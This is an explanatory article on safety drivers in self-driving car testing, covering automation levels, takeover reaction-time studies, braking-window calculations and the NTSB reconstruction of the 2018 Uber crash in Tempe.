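# Safety drivers in automated-vehicle testing, and designing test cars so that a person can stop them

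## What is a safety driver there to do?

A safety driver is a trained person who sits in the driver's seat of a test vehicle, supervises its automated driving system, and takes over when the system makes a mistake. Companies need safety drivers because they test self-driving cars on public roads, among people who have no part in the test, before the software can drive safely on its own. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had covered about 20 million test miles on public roads by January 2020, and The Star (2020) reported that a person had sat behind the wheel for almost all of them. By then, Waymo had signed a multiyear contract for test drivers with Transdev, which also supplies cities with bus drivers and streetcar conductors.

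The job goes by several names. Waymo has called its safety drivers autonomous specialists, and California regulators call them autonomous vehicle test drivers. SAE International, an engineering society, uses the term "in-vehicle fallback test driver" in *J3018* (2020), its guidance for road testing.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs all of what engineers call the dynamic driving task. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the 2026 testing rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines that task to include steering, controlling speed, detecting and responding to objects, planning maneuvers, and signaling, but not choosing the destination.

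SAE International sorts driving automation into levels numbered 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver supervises throughout and must be ready to take control "with or without warning," according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. Level 2 is driver assistance, and the person is always responsible. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) examines one Level 2 product, the supervised form of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. The trade magazine Assembly reported that SAE's 2021 revision named Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems" and kept the term ADS (automated driving system) for Levels 3 to 5.

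At Level 3, the person may stop supervising but must resume driving when the vehicle issues a takeover request. Under SAE International's *J3016* (2018), the request must come early enough for a typical person to respond. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person to take over. If something fails, the ADS brings the vehicle to a stable stop by itself, and anyone on board is a passenger. Level 5 is the same, but without limits on where the system can drive.

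SAE International classifies an automated vehicle by what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do, so a Level 4 prototype is Level 4 even while a safety driver has to supervise it. The safety driver does the same work as the driver of a Level 2 car, but the prototype may have no dependable way to warn them, because the finished system will never have to hand control to a driver.

A vehicle designed to run without a supervisor still needs one during testing, because the automatic fallback that would make the person unnecessary is itself unfinished and under test. After simulation and closed-course trials, Waymo drove more than 2.7 million miles in San Francisco in 2021 with specialists at the wheel (Waymo, 2022). It used those miles to train the system, check that its simulations were realistic and measure the software's performance in dense traffic and varied weather. The California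 DMV requires a manufacturer to complete 50,000 miles with test drivers, or 500,000 if the vehicle is a heavy truck, before it can apply to test without them.

### The job, step by step

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), a voluntary industry code, gives the safety driver two functions, anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle during one. In practice, the driver watches the road and the system, judges whether the system is about to make a mistake, acts if it is, and records what happened.

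A safety driver watches the road, as any driver does, and also watches the automated driving system (ADS). According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), Waymo's operators monitor the scene and stay ready to take control, but do not navigate, plan a path or work the controls. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, California DMV distinguishes between how the steering and brakes are responding and how the ADS is responding to its surroundings. A driver who sees a red light ahead, for example, must also notice whether the car has begun to slow for it.

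Safety drivers also need judgment, which depends on knowing the software's weak points. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium wants drivers who understand the limits of each sensor and expect failure even after long runs of success. Drivers must also decide when to intervene. Stepping in early prevents engineers from seeing the behavior they came to observe, but waiting reduces the safety margin. Argo AI, which was then developing self-driving technology for Ford, addressed this with a "no heroes" policy. Its president, Peter Rander, explained in Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles* that the car should "experience life" but that drivers must not let it get too close to trouble.

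An intervention is any human action meant to change what the vehicle is doing. Usually the safety driver brakes or steers, and from that moment is an ordinary driver. A disengagement is the switch from automated to manual control, whether the person or the system starts it.

Disengagement counts are hard to interpret. People in the industry use the word for any switch to manual driving, including one at the end of a planned test or before a rest break, and the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium avoids the term for that reason. California's old reporting rule nominally covered only technology failures and safety-related takeovers, but the California DMV later said it had also included routine and precautionary ones. The DMV dropped the rule in 2026 because the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Manufacturers now report cases when a test driver takes over because a malfunction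 keeps the ADS from driving reliably. That definition fits a failed sensor more easily than a single misjudgment by a working system.

Waymo's engineers learn more from disengagements by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not intervened, a method Schwall and colleagues describe. The engineers start the software from the car's position and speed just before the disengagement, feed it the recorded sensor data, and simulate the next few seconds. If the simulated car overlaps with another road user, they model how that person would have reacted and run the encounter again. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. In 6.1 million supervised miles around Phoenix in 2019, the simulations produced 29 contacts that the drivers had prevented, or about one every 210,000 miles, and none looked likely to cause severe injury. Waymo built the behavior models itself,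 and its engineers call such results informative but not definitive.

### An ordinary shift

Under the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's code, operations staff start the shift by briefing the crew on software changes since its last drive, known limitations, the route and the weather. The crew then walks around the vehicle and checks the tires, windshield, lights and sensors. On the road, the driver may not use a phone, eat or wear earbuds, and conversation should stick to the safe operation of the car. The baseline is a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated driving. Afterward, the crew reviews the drive with engineers, logs faults and documents each unplanned intervention.

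Axios described safety drivers sitting with their fingers lightly cupped around the wheel and a foot hovering over the pedals. A colleague in the passenger seat typically annotated the drive on a laptop, and the two swapped places often. Training lasted at least a month and included track sessions in which an instructor could use a computer to swing the steering wheel hard to the left without warning.

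A former Waymo operator who had worked on the San Francisco tests told Reuters in 2021 that he intervened roughly 30 times in a day, according to Insurance Journal's *It Turns Out That Humans Are Secret Weapon for Autonomous Vehicle Startups*. He sometimes intervened because the car did not stop fast enough for a red light or because the vehicle in front slowed abruptly. "You are on your toes," he said, and he recalled behavior he had not predicted at all.

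This number comes from one anonymous witness, but it can be compared with Waymo's simulations. If fewer than one intervention in 1,000 prevents a contact, a driver who intervenes 30 times a day would prevent a contact less than once every 33 working days. The true rate in San Francisco may be higher, because the Phoenix count includes routine switches and San Francisco's streets are denser. Even so, most interventions are precautions, and the driver cannot know at the time which ones will prevent a contact.

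### Announced and silent failures

In some interventions, the person responds to a takeover request, a clear cue such as a chime or a light that the system gives when it detects a limit or a fault. In a silent failure, the ADS does not detect its error and so gives no warning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) write in *From Awareness to Intent* that the system typically keeps driving, but its model of the road no longer matches the actual road. It may have missed a hazard or planned a path that runs into one. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* lists causes including malfunctions, limits that the system cannot recognize, and objects that it misclassifies.

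Silent failures are hard for a safety driver to catch in time because no takeover request immediately alerts the driver that the car needs help. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the only sign of a silent failure is that the car doesn't brake. At first, a car that will brake late behaves just like one that won't brake at all, and a driver who waits to see which it is uses up the time needed to stop. The late stops at red lights in the Reuters account seem to be examples of this problem.

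Wang and colleagues observe that most studies of drivers and automation concern takeover requests, although silent failures are probably more common in Level 2 cars. In one experiment cited in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane when the automation switched off without warning, even though this is a cruder fault than steering toward a hazard with no sign of trouble.

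### Where the supervisor sits

Companies have arranged human supervision in five main ways.

- A single safety driver sits at the wheel with the full set of controls.
- A crew of two adds a colleague who watches the software and takes notes, an arrangement that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends for early-stage testing.
- A safety monitor rides in the passenger seat without a full set of driving controls, as at Pony.ai in 2021, where that person had a red button to stop the car.
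- A chase car carries the supervisor behind a test vehicle that has no driver aboard.
- A remote operator supervises over a communications link, and may either drive the vehicle in real time or only advise the ADS and order it to stop.

### The risk to everyone else

Other road users did not volunteer for these tests. In *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, the technology writer Brad Templeton conceded in 2018 that supervised testing puts the public at risk, but compared this with the risk the public already accepts from teenagers learning to drive on real roads beside an instructor, who often has a second brake pedal. Teenagers can learn only the basics in empty parking lots, and test tracks have the same limitation for automated cars. The public arguably gets more in return for the risk from automated cars, because a software fix improves the whole fleet rather than one driver.

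Templeton also saw weaknesses in the comparison. Developers have billions of dollars and could pay for safer methods if any existed. Supervising a car is also harder than teaching a learner, because the supervision goes on so long and because the better the car drives, the easier it is to stop paying attention.

He considered the risk acceptable if the car and its supervisor together crash no more often than an ordinary driver, whose rate he put at one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. A car that needs its driver to intervene every 13 miles, the figure then reported for Uber, meets that standard only if the driver misses no more than about one failure in 38,000. At one intervention per 80,000 miles, a figure Google once reported, the driver could miss one in six. Both calculations assume that every miss ends in a crash. The case for road testing therefore depends on the driver's miss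 rate, which a company has to measure.

Templeton argued that simulators reproduce sensor data poorly and that nobody would trust a car without a record on real roads. Michael DeKort replied that developers should do at least 99.99% of the work in simulation, and predicted thousands of accidents if they did not. Waymo's 2019 driving around Phoenix involved no severe injuries, which is evidence against DeKort's forecast for one well-funded developer but weak evidence about a careless one. Philip Koopman, a researcher in automated-vehicle safety, warned Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that companies have significant incentives to cut corners in ways that endanger other road users.

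### Two answers

Much of the industry's guidance treats a trained and attentive person as an adequate safeguard, and calls for driving-record checks, track exercises, rest breaks and cameras that monitor the driver's eyes. The other view is that intervention must be engineered into the vehicle so that it works quickly and every time. Koopman discussed both in *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), six years after an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. He recommended J3018 as a minimum but found in it an implicit assumption that training will make testing safe enough. He wanted companies to measure whether their drivers catch failures, and to build the stop button and takeover controls to ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for safety-critical electronics, even though the rest of the prototype need not meet it.

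A company can act on both answers, but they differ on what to do when an alert driver still fails. Koopman and Beth Osyk argued in *Safety Argument Consideration for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) that a credible safety case depends on the supervisor's alertness and skill, and on whether the system fails in ways that a person can catch. Training can improve alertness and skill, but it cannot lengthen the time between the first sign of a failure and the last moment at which braking still prevents the crash.

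## How much time does a person have to notice a failure and brake?

A car at 30 mph travels 13.4 meters every second, even while the safety driver is working out that something is wrong. The driver's response time runs from a cue to the start of braking or steering. The time budget runs from the first cue that something is wrong to the last moment when action can still prevent the crash. To prevent a crash, the driver has to respond within that budget, with a little time left for the brakes to take hold.

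### From seeing to stopping

The driver must see the cue, understand it, decide to brake, and move a foot to the pedal. Brake pressure then has to build before the car slows at its full rate. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides the human part similarly, into perception, mental processing, choice of a response, getting the hands and feet into position, and the action itself.

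Keeping a foot over the brake saves a safety driver most of the time needed to move it there, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to notice a failure and decide to brake. That time may be even longer than usual in a silent failure, because the driver has to notice that something did not happen.

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t is the whole delay before the brakes take hold, and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car covers at full speed during the delay, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. With a delay of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 8 m/s², a car at 30 mph travels 20 meters before it begins to slow and another 11 meters before it stops. At 45 mph, the two distances are 30 and 25 meters. At city speeds, then, the delay can account for more of the stopping distance than the braking does.

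### Waiting for the car to brake

An ordinary driver who sees a stopped truck ahead brakes when it seems right. A safety driver expects the ADS to brake, and cannot tell that it has missed the truck until the car passes the point where it normally starts braking.

Suppose the ADS normally brakes at a comfortable rate, a_comfortable. To stop at the truck from speed v, it has to begin braking at a distance of v²/(2·a_comfortable). A person who brakes as hard as the tires allow, at a_emergency, can begin as late as v²/(2·a_emergency). If the ADS has missed the truck, the car drives from the first point to the second at constant speed. Dividing the distance between them by v gives the time available:

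window = (v/2) × (1/a_comfortable − 1/a_emergency)

If the ADS silently fails to brake for a stationary obstacle, the driver has to notice and brake between the point where the ADS would normally start braking and the last point where an emergency stop can still prevent a collision. This example assumes round figures of 3 m/s² for comfortable braking and 8 m/s² for an emergency stop on a dry road. At 30 mph, the ADS would normally start braking 30 meters from the obstacle, and the last chance to stop comes at 11 meters. The car covers the 19 meters between those points in 1.4 seconds. At 45 mph, the driver has 2.1 seconds.

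| Assumed braking rates (ADS normally, then driver in an emergency) | Window at 30 mph | Window at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, 3 and 8 m/s² | 1.4 s | 2.1 s |
| Wet road, 3 and 5 m/s² | 0.9 s | 1.3 s |
| Wet road, ADS brakes earlier and more gently, 2 and 5 m/s² | 2.0 s | 3.0 s |

In rain, the driver's last chance to brake comes sooner. If the ADS brakes as it does on a dry road, the driver has about a third less time to notice a failure and brake, but if it brakes earlier and more gently, the driver has more time than on a dry road. Engineers therefore partly determine how much time the driver has when they decide how the car normally brakes.

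The brakes also take time to respond. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) models a vehicle's response to its driver with a lag of 0.3 seconds. Subtracting that lag from the time available leaves the person about 1.1 seconds at 30 mph and 1.8 seconds at 45 mph on a dry road.

The window is longer at the higher speed because comfortable braking has to begin much farther from the obstacle. Higher speeds are still not safer, because an equally late response ends in a harder crash. If the brakes take hold x seconds after the window closes, the car hits the obstacle at √(2·a_emergency·v·x). With a delay of a quarter of a second, the car hits it at 16 mph if it was initially traveling at 30 mph, and at 20 mph if it was traveling at 45 mph. If nobody brakes, the car reaches the obstacle 2.2 seconds after the normal braking point at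 30 mph and 3.4 seconds after it at 45 mph.

The same formula works for slower traffic ahead if the closing speed replaces v. If a car doing 45 mph comes up behind a line of vehicles moving steadily at 30 mph, the closing speed is 15 mph. The window is then only 0.7 seconds, although a collision at that closing speed is less severe.

A sudden hazard is different because the driver has no reason to wait and see whether the ADS brakes. If a child runs into the road 25 meters ahead of a car traveling at 30 mph, the ADS ought to brake at once. The driver's time budget is the time to reach the child minus the time the car would take to cover its emergency braking distance, both at the initial speed. This is D/v − v/(2·a_emergency), where D is the distance to the child, or about 1.0 second. A driver who brakes without waiting for the ADS can use all of that time to react.

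The derivation also overestimates how well the driver can do, because it assumes that the driver knows exactly where the car should begin to brake. In real systems that point varies, and a driver who has watched the car brake late and stop safely many times will probably wait a little longer the next time. The driver can avoid this problem only by taking over before the normal braking point, but then the car's own braking goes untested.

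### When the clock starts

People have no fixed response time that engineers can compare with the time available. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* explains that drivers respond when events violate their expectations, so response time should be measured from the moment of surprise. Drivers respond quickly when a lead vehicle brakes hard and later when a situation develops slowly. Laboratory tests in which people respond to a sound or a brake light therefore tend to predict responses that are too late for sudden conflicts and too early for gradual ones.

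When a car fails to brake for a stopped truck and gives no warning, the conflict is gradual. The driver may have seen the truck from 200 meters away and not been surprised by it. The driver is surprised that the car isn't slowing, which becomes apparent only after some of the time available to respond has passed.

Wang and Zhou found some evidence that drivers who supervise a Level 2 car compare its braking with a person's. They fitted a model to how drivers braked behind another vehicle after taking over, then used it to simulate how a person would have handled the approach before the takeover. The model's main input was looming, which is the closing speed divided by the remaining gap. When looming rose above what the model predicted for a human driver, a takeover became more likely. Each extra 0.01 per second of this excess raised the odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second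 by about 20%. Adding the excess to a model that already included closing speed and looming improved its predictions only slightly.

### Measured takeover times

In most experiments, the car issues a takeover request and researchers time the person's response, which is an easier test than a silent failure. An early and influential example is the 2013 experiment that Gold, Damböck and colleagues reported in *Take over!*. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator and analyzed the results of 28. The simulated car drove itself along a three-lane freeway at 120 km/h (75 mph) while the participants worked on a visually demanding task on a tablet or a screen in the center console. The experimenters had told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. A lead vehicle then swerved aside to reveal a crash in their lane, and the takeover request sounded at the same moment,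 either 5 or 7 seconds before the car would have reached the crash.

People with a 5-second warning began to brake after 2.06 seconds on average (standard deviation, SD, 0.34), and people with a 7-second warning after 3.10 seconds (SD 0.66). For steering, the averages were 2.27 seconds (SD 0.66) and 3.65 seconds (SD 1.33). The group with the 5-second warning responded faster but made worse decisions. Three of its 15 members made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

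A short response time can simply mean that the person had no time to do anything else. The slower group was still better off, according to the stopping-distance formula. After the average delay, a driver in the 5-second group had 98 meters left and needed to brake at 5.7 m/s² to stop in time, while a driver in the 7-second group had 130 meters left and needed only 4.3 m/s².

Gold and colleagues also had a comparison group drive the same route by hand, with no warning. These drivers are closer to a safety driver than the tablet users are, because they were watching the road with their hands on the wheel. In the 5-second version of the scenario, they responded an average of 1.23 seconds after the crash came into view, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. That is slightly longer than the 1.1 seconds available to the person in the 30 mph example, and shorter than the 1.8 seconds at 45 mph.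 The average comes from only four people, after the researchers excluded a fifth who had moved before the crash was visible. All four were responding to a sudden event, and they knew that nobody else would brake for them.

Six years later, Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave them 520 average takeover times for different experimental conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car gave a 60-second countdown, so it mostly reflects people who saw no need to hurry. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a review in which drivers without time pressure took a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than drivers under pressure.

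Some of the data that Zhang and colleagues gathered come closer to a safety driver's situation. In the 62 conditions with Level 2 automation, where the person was supposed to be watching the road, the mean response time was 2.14 seconds. It was 2.40 seconds in the 34 conditions with no takeover request and 2.75 seconds in the conditions with one. When researchers tested both versions in the same experiment, however, a request shortened the response by an average of 0.58 seconds. The 2.40- and 2.75-second means don't isolate the effect of a request because they come from sets of experiments that also differed in other ways, including how urgent the situation was.

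Even these subsets do not match a safety driver's job. The meta-analysis left out experiments that required participants to keep a hand on the wheel, as many safety drivers do. Trained drivers should also be faster than people taking over for the first time, since participants responded about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Other features of the data make the average response times look too short. The original researchers left participants who never responded out of their averages. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used real cars.

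*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a more recent review of 100 articles, compares how long people need with how long researchers give them. In one simulator experiment it describes, young drivers were slow to respond even with no secondary task, taking an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, with standard deviations of about a second. They had 7 seconds before the collision, so they may not have responded as fast as they could.

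Liang and colleagues consider a warning sufficient if it covers the takeover time plus a buffer for steadying the car and carrying out a maneuver. Across ten experiments that recommended a warning time, the takeover averaged 2.65 seconds and the recommended buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, so the average recommended warning came 8.65 seconds before the obstacle or other limit of the system. By the same measure, the safety driver has 2.2 seconds at 30 mph and 3.4 seconds at 45 mph between the normal braking point and the obstacle.

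Part of that difference is justified, because many of the participants were reading, watching videos or talking on the phone, and a safety driver should not need time to put a phone down. But designers of a Level 3 car can give the driver more time by making the car issue its request earlier. In a silent failure the car issues no request, and the driver has only the time between when the car would normally brake and when braking would be too late.

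### The slow responses matter most

The average response time is a poor guide to the risk of a crash because response times are skewed to the right. Most cluster near the short end, and a minority are much longer. Zhang and colleagues point out that these outliers determine the risk of collision, and that a crash may come from an extreme case such as a driver who has fallen asleep. They also found that conditions with longer average times had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. A change that slows the typical driver by half a second therefore probably slows the slowest drivers by more.

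A driver whose median response time equals the time available will respond too late in half of failures. Catching 99 failures in 100 requires a 99th-percentile response time no longer than the time available, and few studies publish enough data to calculate that percentile. Attention also fades over a long shift, so a driver's slowest responses on the road may be slower than any measured in a short experiment.

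People take longer to respond to an event they aren't expecting. In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, Ansar and Farooq (2024) recorded 304 takeovers by 104 people in a virtual-reality simulator. Participants took 2.63 seconds on average to respond when the car requested a takeover, but they already knew what the experiment would ask them to do. To estimate the time for a driver who isn't expecting the event, Ansar and Farooq multiplied the average by 1.35, a correction factor from earlier work, and got 3.55 seconds. A safety driver is somewhere between these two cases, knowing that the car will fail eventually but not when or where.

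### The sub-second figures from California

Real test drivers appear to react much faster than people in simulators. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analyzed the disengagement reports that companies filed with the California DMV for September 2014 to November 2015. Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, and Mercedes-Benz reported exact reaction times, which averaged 0.83 seconds over 165 system failures at Google and 0.84 seconds over 487 at Mercedes-Benz. If drivers caught silent failures that quickly, they would usually have time to stop in the 30 mph example.

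Under California's rule at the time, these figures measured the time from when the vehicle alerted the test driver to a technology failure to when the driver assumed manual control. Dixit and colleagues note that this leaves out perception time. A silent failure produces no alert, so the measurement would have no starting point. All 652 times come from failures that the companies classed as system failures, which the driver learned about from the car.

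Google also reported 69 cases in which drivers took control on their own initiative because safe operation required it, as a driver must when a failure is silent. The company's simulations indicated that 13 of those cases would otherwise have ended in a collision. The 0.83-second average does not include the 69 cases, and the data do not show how long the drivers took to notice the problems or how many problems they noticed too late.

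Reaction times also varied widely. For Mercedes-Benz, the standard deviation was 0.90 seconds and the mean was 0.84 seconds. Since a reaction time cannot be negative, some drivers must have taken far longer than the mean. Other companies' drivers were slower on average. Liang and colleagues cite a later collection of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose average reaction times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

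The California figures still give a rough estimate of how long a driver takes to act once they know they need to. On a dry road at 30 mph, the driver has about 1.1 seconds. If acting takes 0.8 seconds, about 0.3 seconds remain to notice that the car isn't braking. A car braking normally at 3 m/s² would slow by only about 2 mph in that time, so the driver would have to notice that this very small drop in speed hadn't happened. At 45 mph, about 1.0 second remains. On the wet road in the example, about 0.2 seconds remain at 45 mph and none at 30 mph.

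### Touching a control and avoiding the crash

Studies also differ in when they stop timing the driver's response. Liang and colleagues found that some researchers stop at the first visible sign that the person is ready to drive, such as hands returning to the wheel or a finger pressing a button. Others wait for the first conscious input, usually defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues prefer to wait for conscious input, partly because the time people take to get their hands and feet ready changes little between situations. This movement seems to be largely a reflex, so a quick touch is poor evidence that the driver has understood what is happening.

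Neither definition requires the driver to avoid anything. In *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021) tested 14 people in a real Toyota on a straight test track at 30 and 50 km/h (19 and 31 mph). They measured the time from an audible takeover request until the automation disengaged, and putting the hands on the wheel was enough to disengage it. They kept other vehicles off the track for safety. The experiment can show how a phone task delays the transfer of control, but not whether the person would have stopped in time.

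Wang and Zhou studied what happens on real roads after a driver takes over. Their dataset, ADAS-TO, has 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. Each clip combines video of the road with records of the car's motion, the driver's inputs and the state of the automation. For most of their analysis, they kept 6,206 takeovers made while the car was holding its lane or following another vehicle, and excluded those in which the driver was only preparing to turn, change lanes or stop at a light.

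In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began braking or steering before the automation disengaged. The driver's median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and it depended partly on how each car's software handled the driver's input. A disengagement log can therefore record an intervention as starting later than it did, though usually only slightly.

The danger often continued after the driver took control. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, in 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, time to collision fell lower in the 5 seconds after disengagement than at any point in the 5 seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average time-to-collision curve reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the driver took over. The median conflict took 2.1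 seconds to resolve, and about a quarter lasted more than 5 seconds.

Time to collision can fall even when the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. To avoid contact with a vehicle moving at a steady speed, a driver must brake at a rate of at least c²/(2s), where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. Time to collision rises only when the driver brakes more than twice as hard, above c²/s. If the driver brakes just hard enough to avoid contact, it falls all the way to zero. The data still show that investigators can learn little from a record of a prompt takeover about how close the car came to a crash.

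The clips can also be used to check the assumption that a safety driver will brake at 8 m/s². Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 cases in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. The median peak deceleration in the 3 seconds after takeover was 3.3 m/s², and only 17% of drivers exceeded 5 m/s². Many probably did not need to brake harder, so these figures do not show how hard they could have braked. But if a safety driver brakes at only 5 m/s² on a dry road, the windows fall to the wet-road values of 0.9 and 1.3 seconds.

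These were ordinary drivers, and a trained one may brake harder and sooner. Waymo's simulations give some idea of how much drivers could gain from better attention alone. The company modeled a human driver who is never impaired and always watches the conflict, in reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. Waymo reported that the modeled driver prevented 62.5% of the crashes by braking or swerving, and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Fatal crashes are an unusually hard test, and the company designed the model as a benchmark for its own software, which prevented 75%. The modeled driver also controlled the car from the start and did not have to wait for an automated system to brake first.

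## What happened in the 2018 Tempe crash, and could the driver have stopped the car?

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own automated driving system. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car.

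The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's recordings are detailed enough to work out how much time the driver had to respond in a real silent failure.

### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry and had working streetlights, and the speed limit was 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing from the median, on the driver's left, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

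Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. After that, the automated driving system relied mainly on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
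| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The ADS predicted an object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and from a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the ADS treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the ADS discarded its tracking history. The sensors followed a person walking across the road for more than four seconds, but her classification kept changing, so the ADS repeatedly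 treated her as a new object with no history. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the ADS predicted from the assumed goal that she would travel along the next lane.

Even if the software had classified the pedestrian correctly, it might not have predicted her path. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from the motion of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian. Uber knew to expect jaywalkers, since its drivers met them routinely and it used motorized dummies to train drivers for such encounters.

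At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS planned to steer right around the object. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the ADS registered an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second without alerting the driver. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, as the ADS began a plan to slow down gradually. Vasquez turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

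The car had slowed by almost 6 mph before the impact, mostly or entirely for a right turn at the next intersection. A supervisor who felt it slowing could have thought it had detected the pedestrian. The ADS reported no sensor or system fault during the trip.

### Why the ADS did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the ADS detected an emergency, it began a one-second pause that Uber called action suppression. During that second, the ADS checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the driver could take over.

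If the hazard was still there after the pause and braking within those limits could prevent the collision, the ADS braked as hard as the limits allowed. If it couldn't, the ADS sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

Uber was worried about false alarms, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* from the same investigation. An unfinished automated driving system sometimes detects hazards that do not exist, and braking violently for them is also dangerous. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking.

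The recorded speeds can be used to estimate how much slower the impact would have been without the rules. When the ADS registered the emergency, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact. Police tests showed that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet if the brakes had acted immediately. With the 0.3-second brake lag used earlier, the car would have hit Herzberg at just under 20 mph, about half the actual speed.

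The limit on how quickly braking could build up also restricted how much the car could slow down before impact. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time that remained. Without action suppression but with both limits in place, the car would still have been going 30 to 35 mph at impact. If braking could have built up at 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph.

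The NTSB accepted that a brief pause could be reasonable in a system prone to false alarms. It criticized Uber for combining the pause with a design that would not brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe, which removed protection that the driver might need. In the most urgent situations, only the driver could brake hard, and the driver had to recognize those situations without help from the car. Uber also expected drivers to intervene in such emergencies only if a collision was imminent, which left them even less time.

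### Why Volvo's emergency braking was off

The XC90 came from the factory with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person was driving, but the car switched them off whenever Uber's ADS was active.

Uber and Volvo gave two technical reasons. The ADS and AEB radars used the same frequencies, so they were likely to interfere with each other. The Volvo's brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if the ADS and the AEB both sent braking commands.

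Volvo later simulated how its collision warning and automatic emergency braking would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the car would have begun braking 1.4 seconds before. With no action by the driver, the car avoided the collision in 17 variations, because slowing down gave Herzberg time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

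These results are probably optimistic. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The system's stated limits were a speed of 43 mph and a speed reduction of 28 mph for a pedestrian. The car was going slightly faster than 43 mph when the AEB would have activated, so a 28 mph reduction would have left it at about 16 mph, not below 10 mph.

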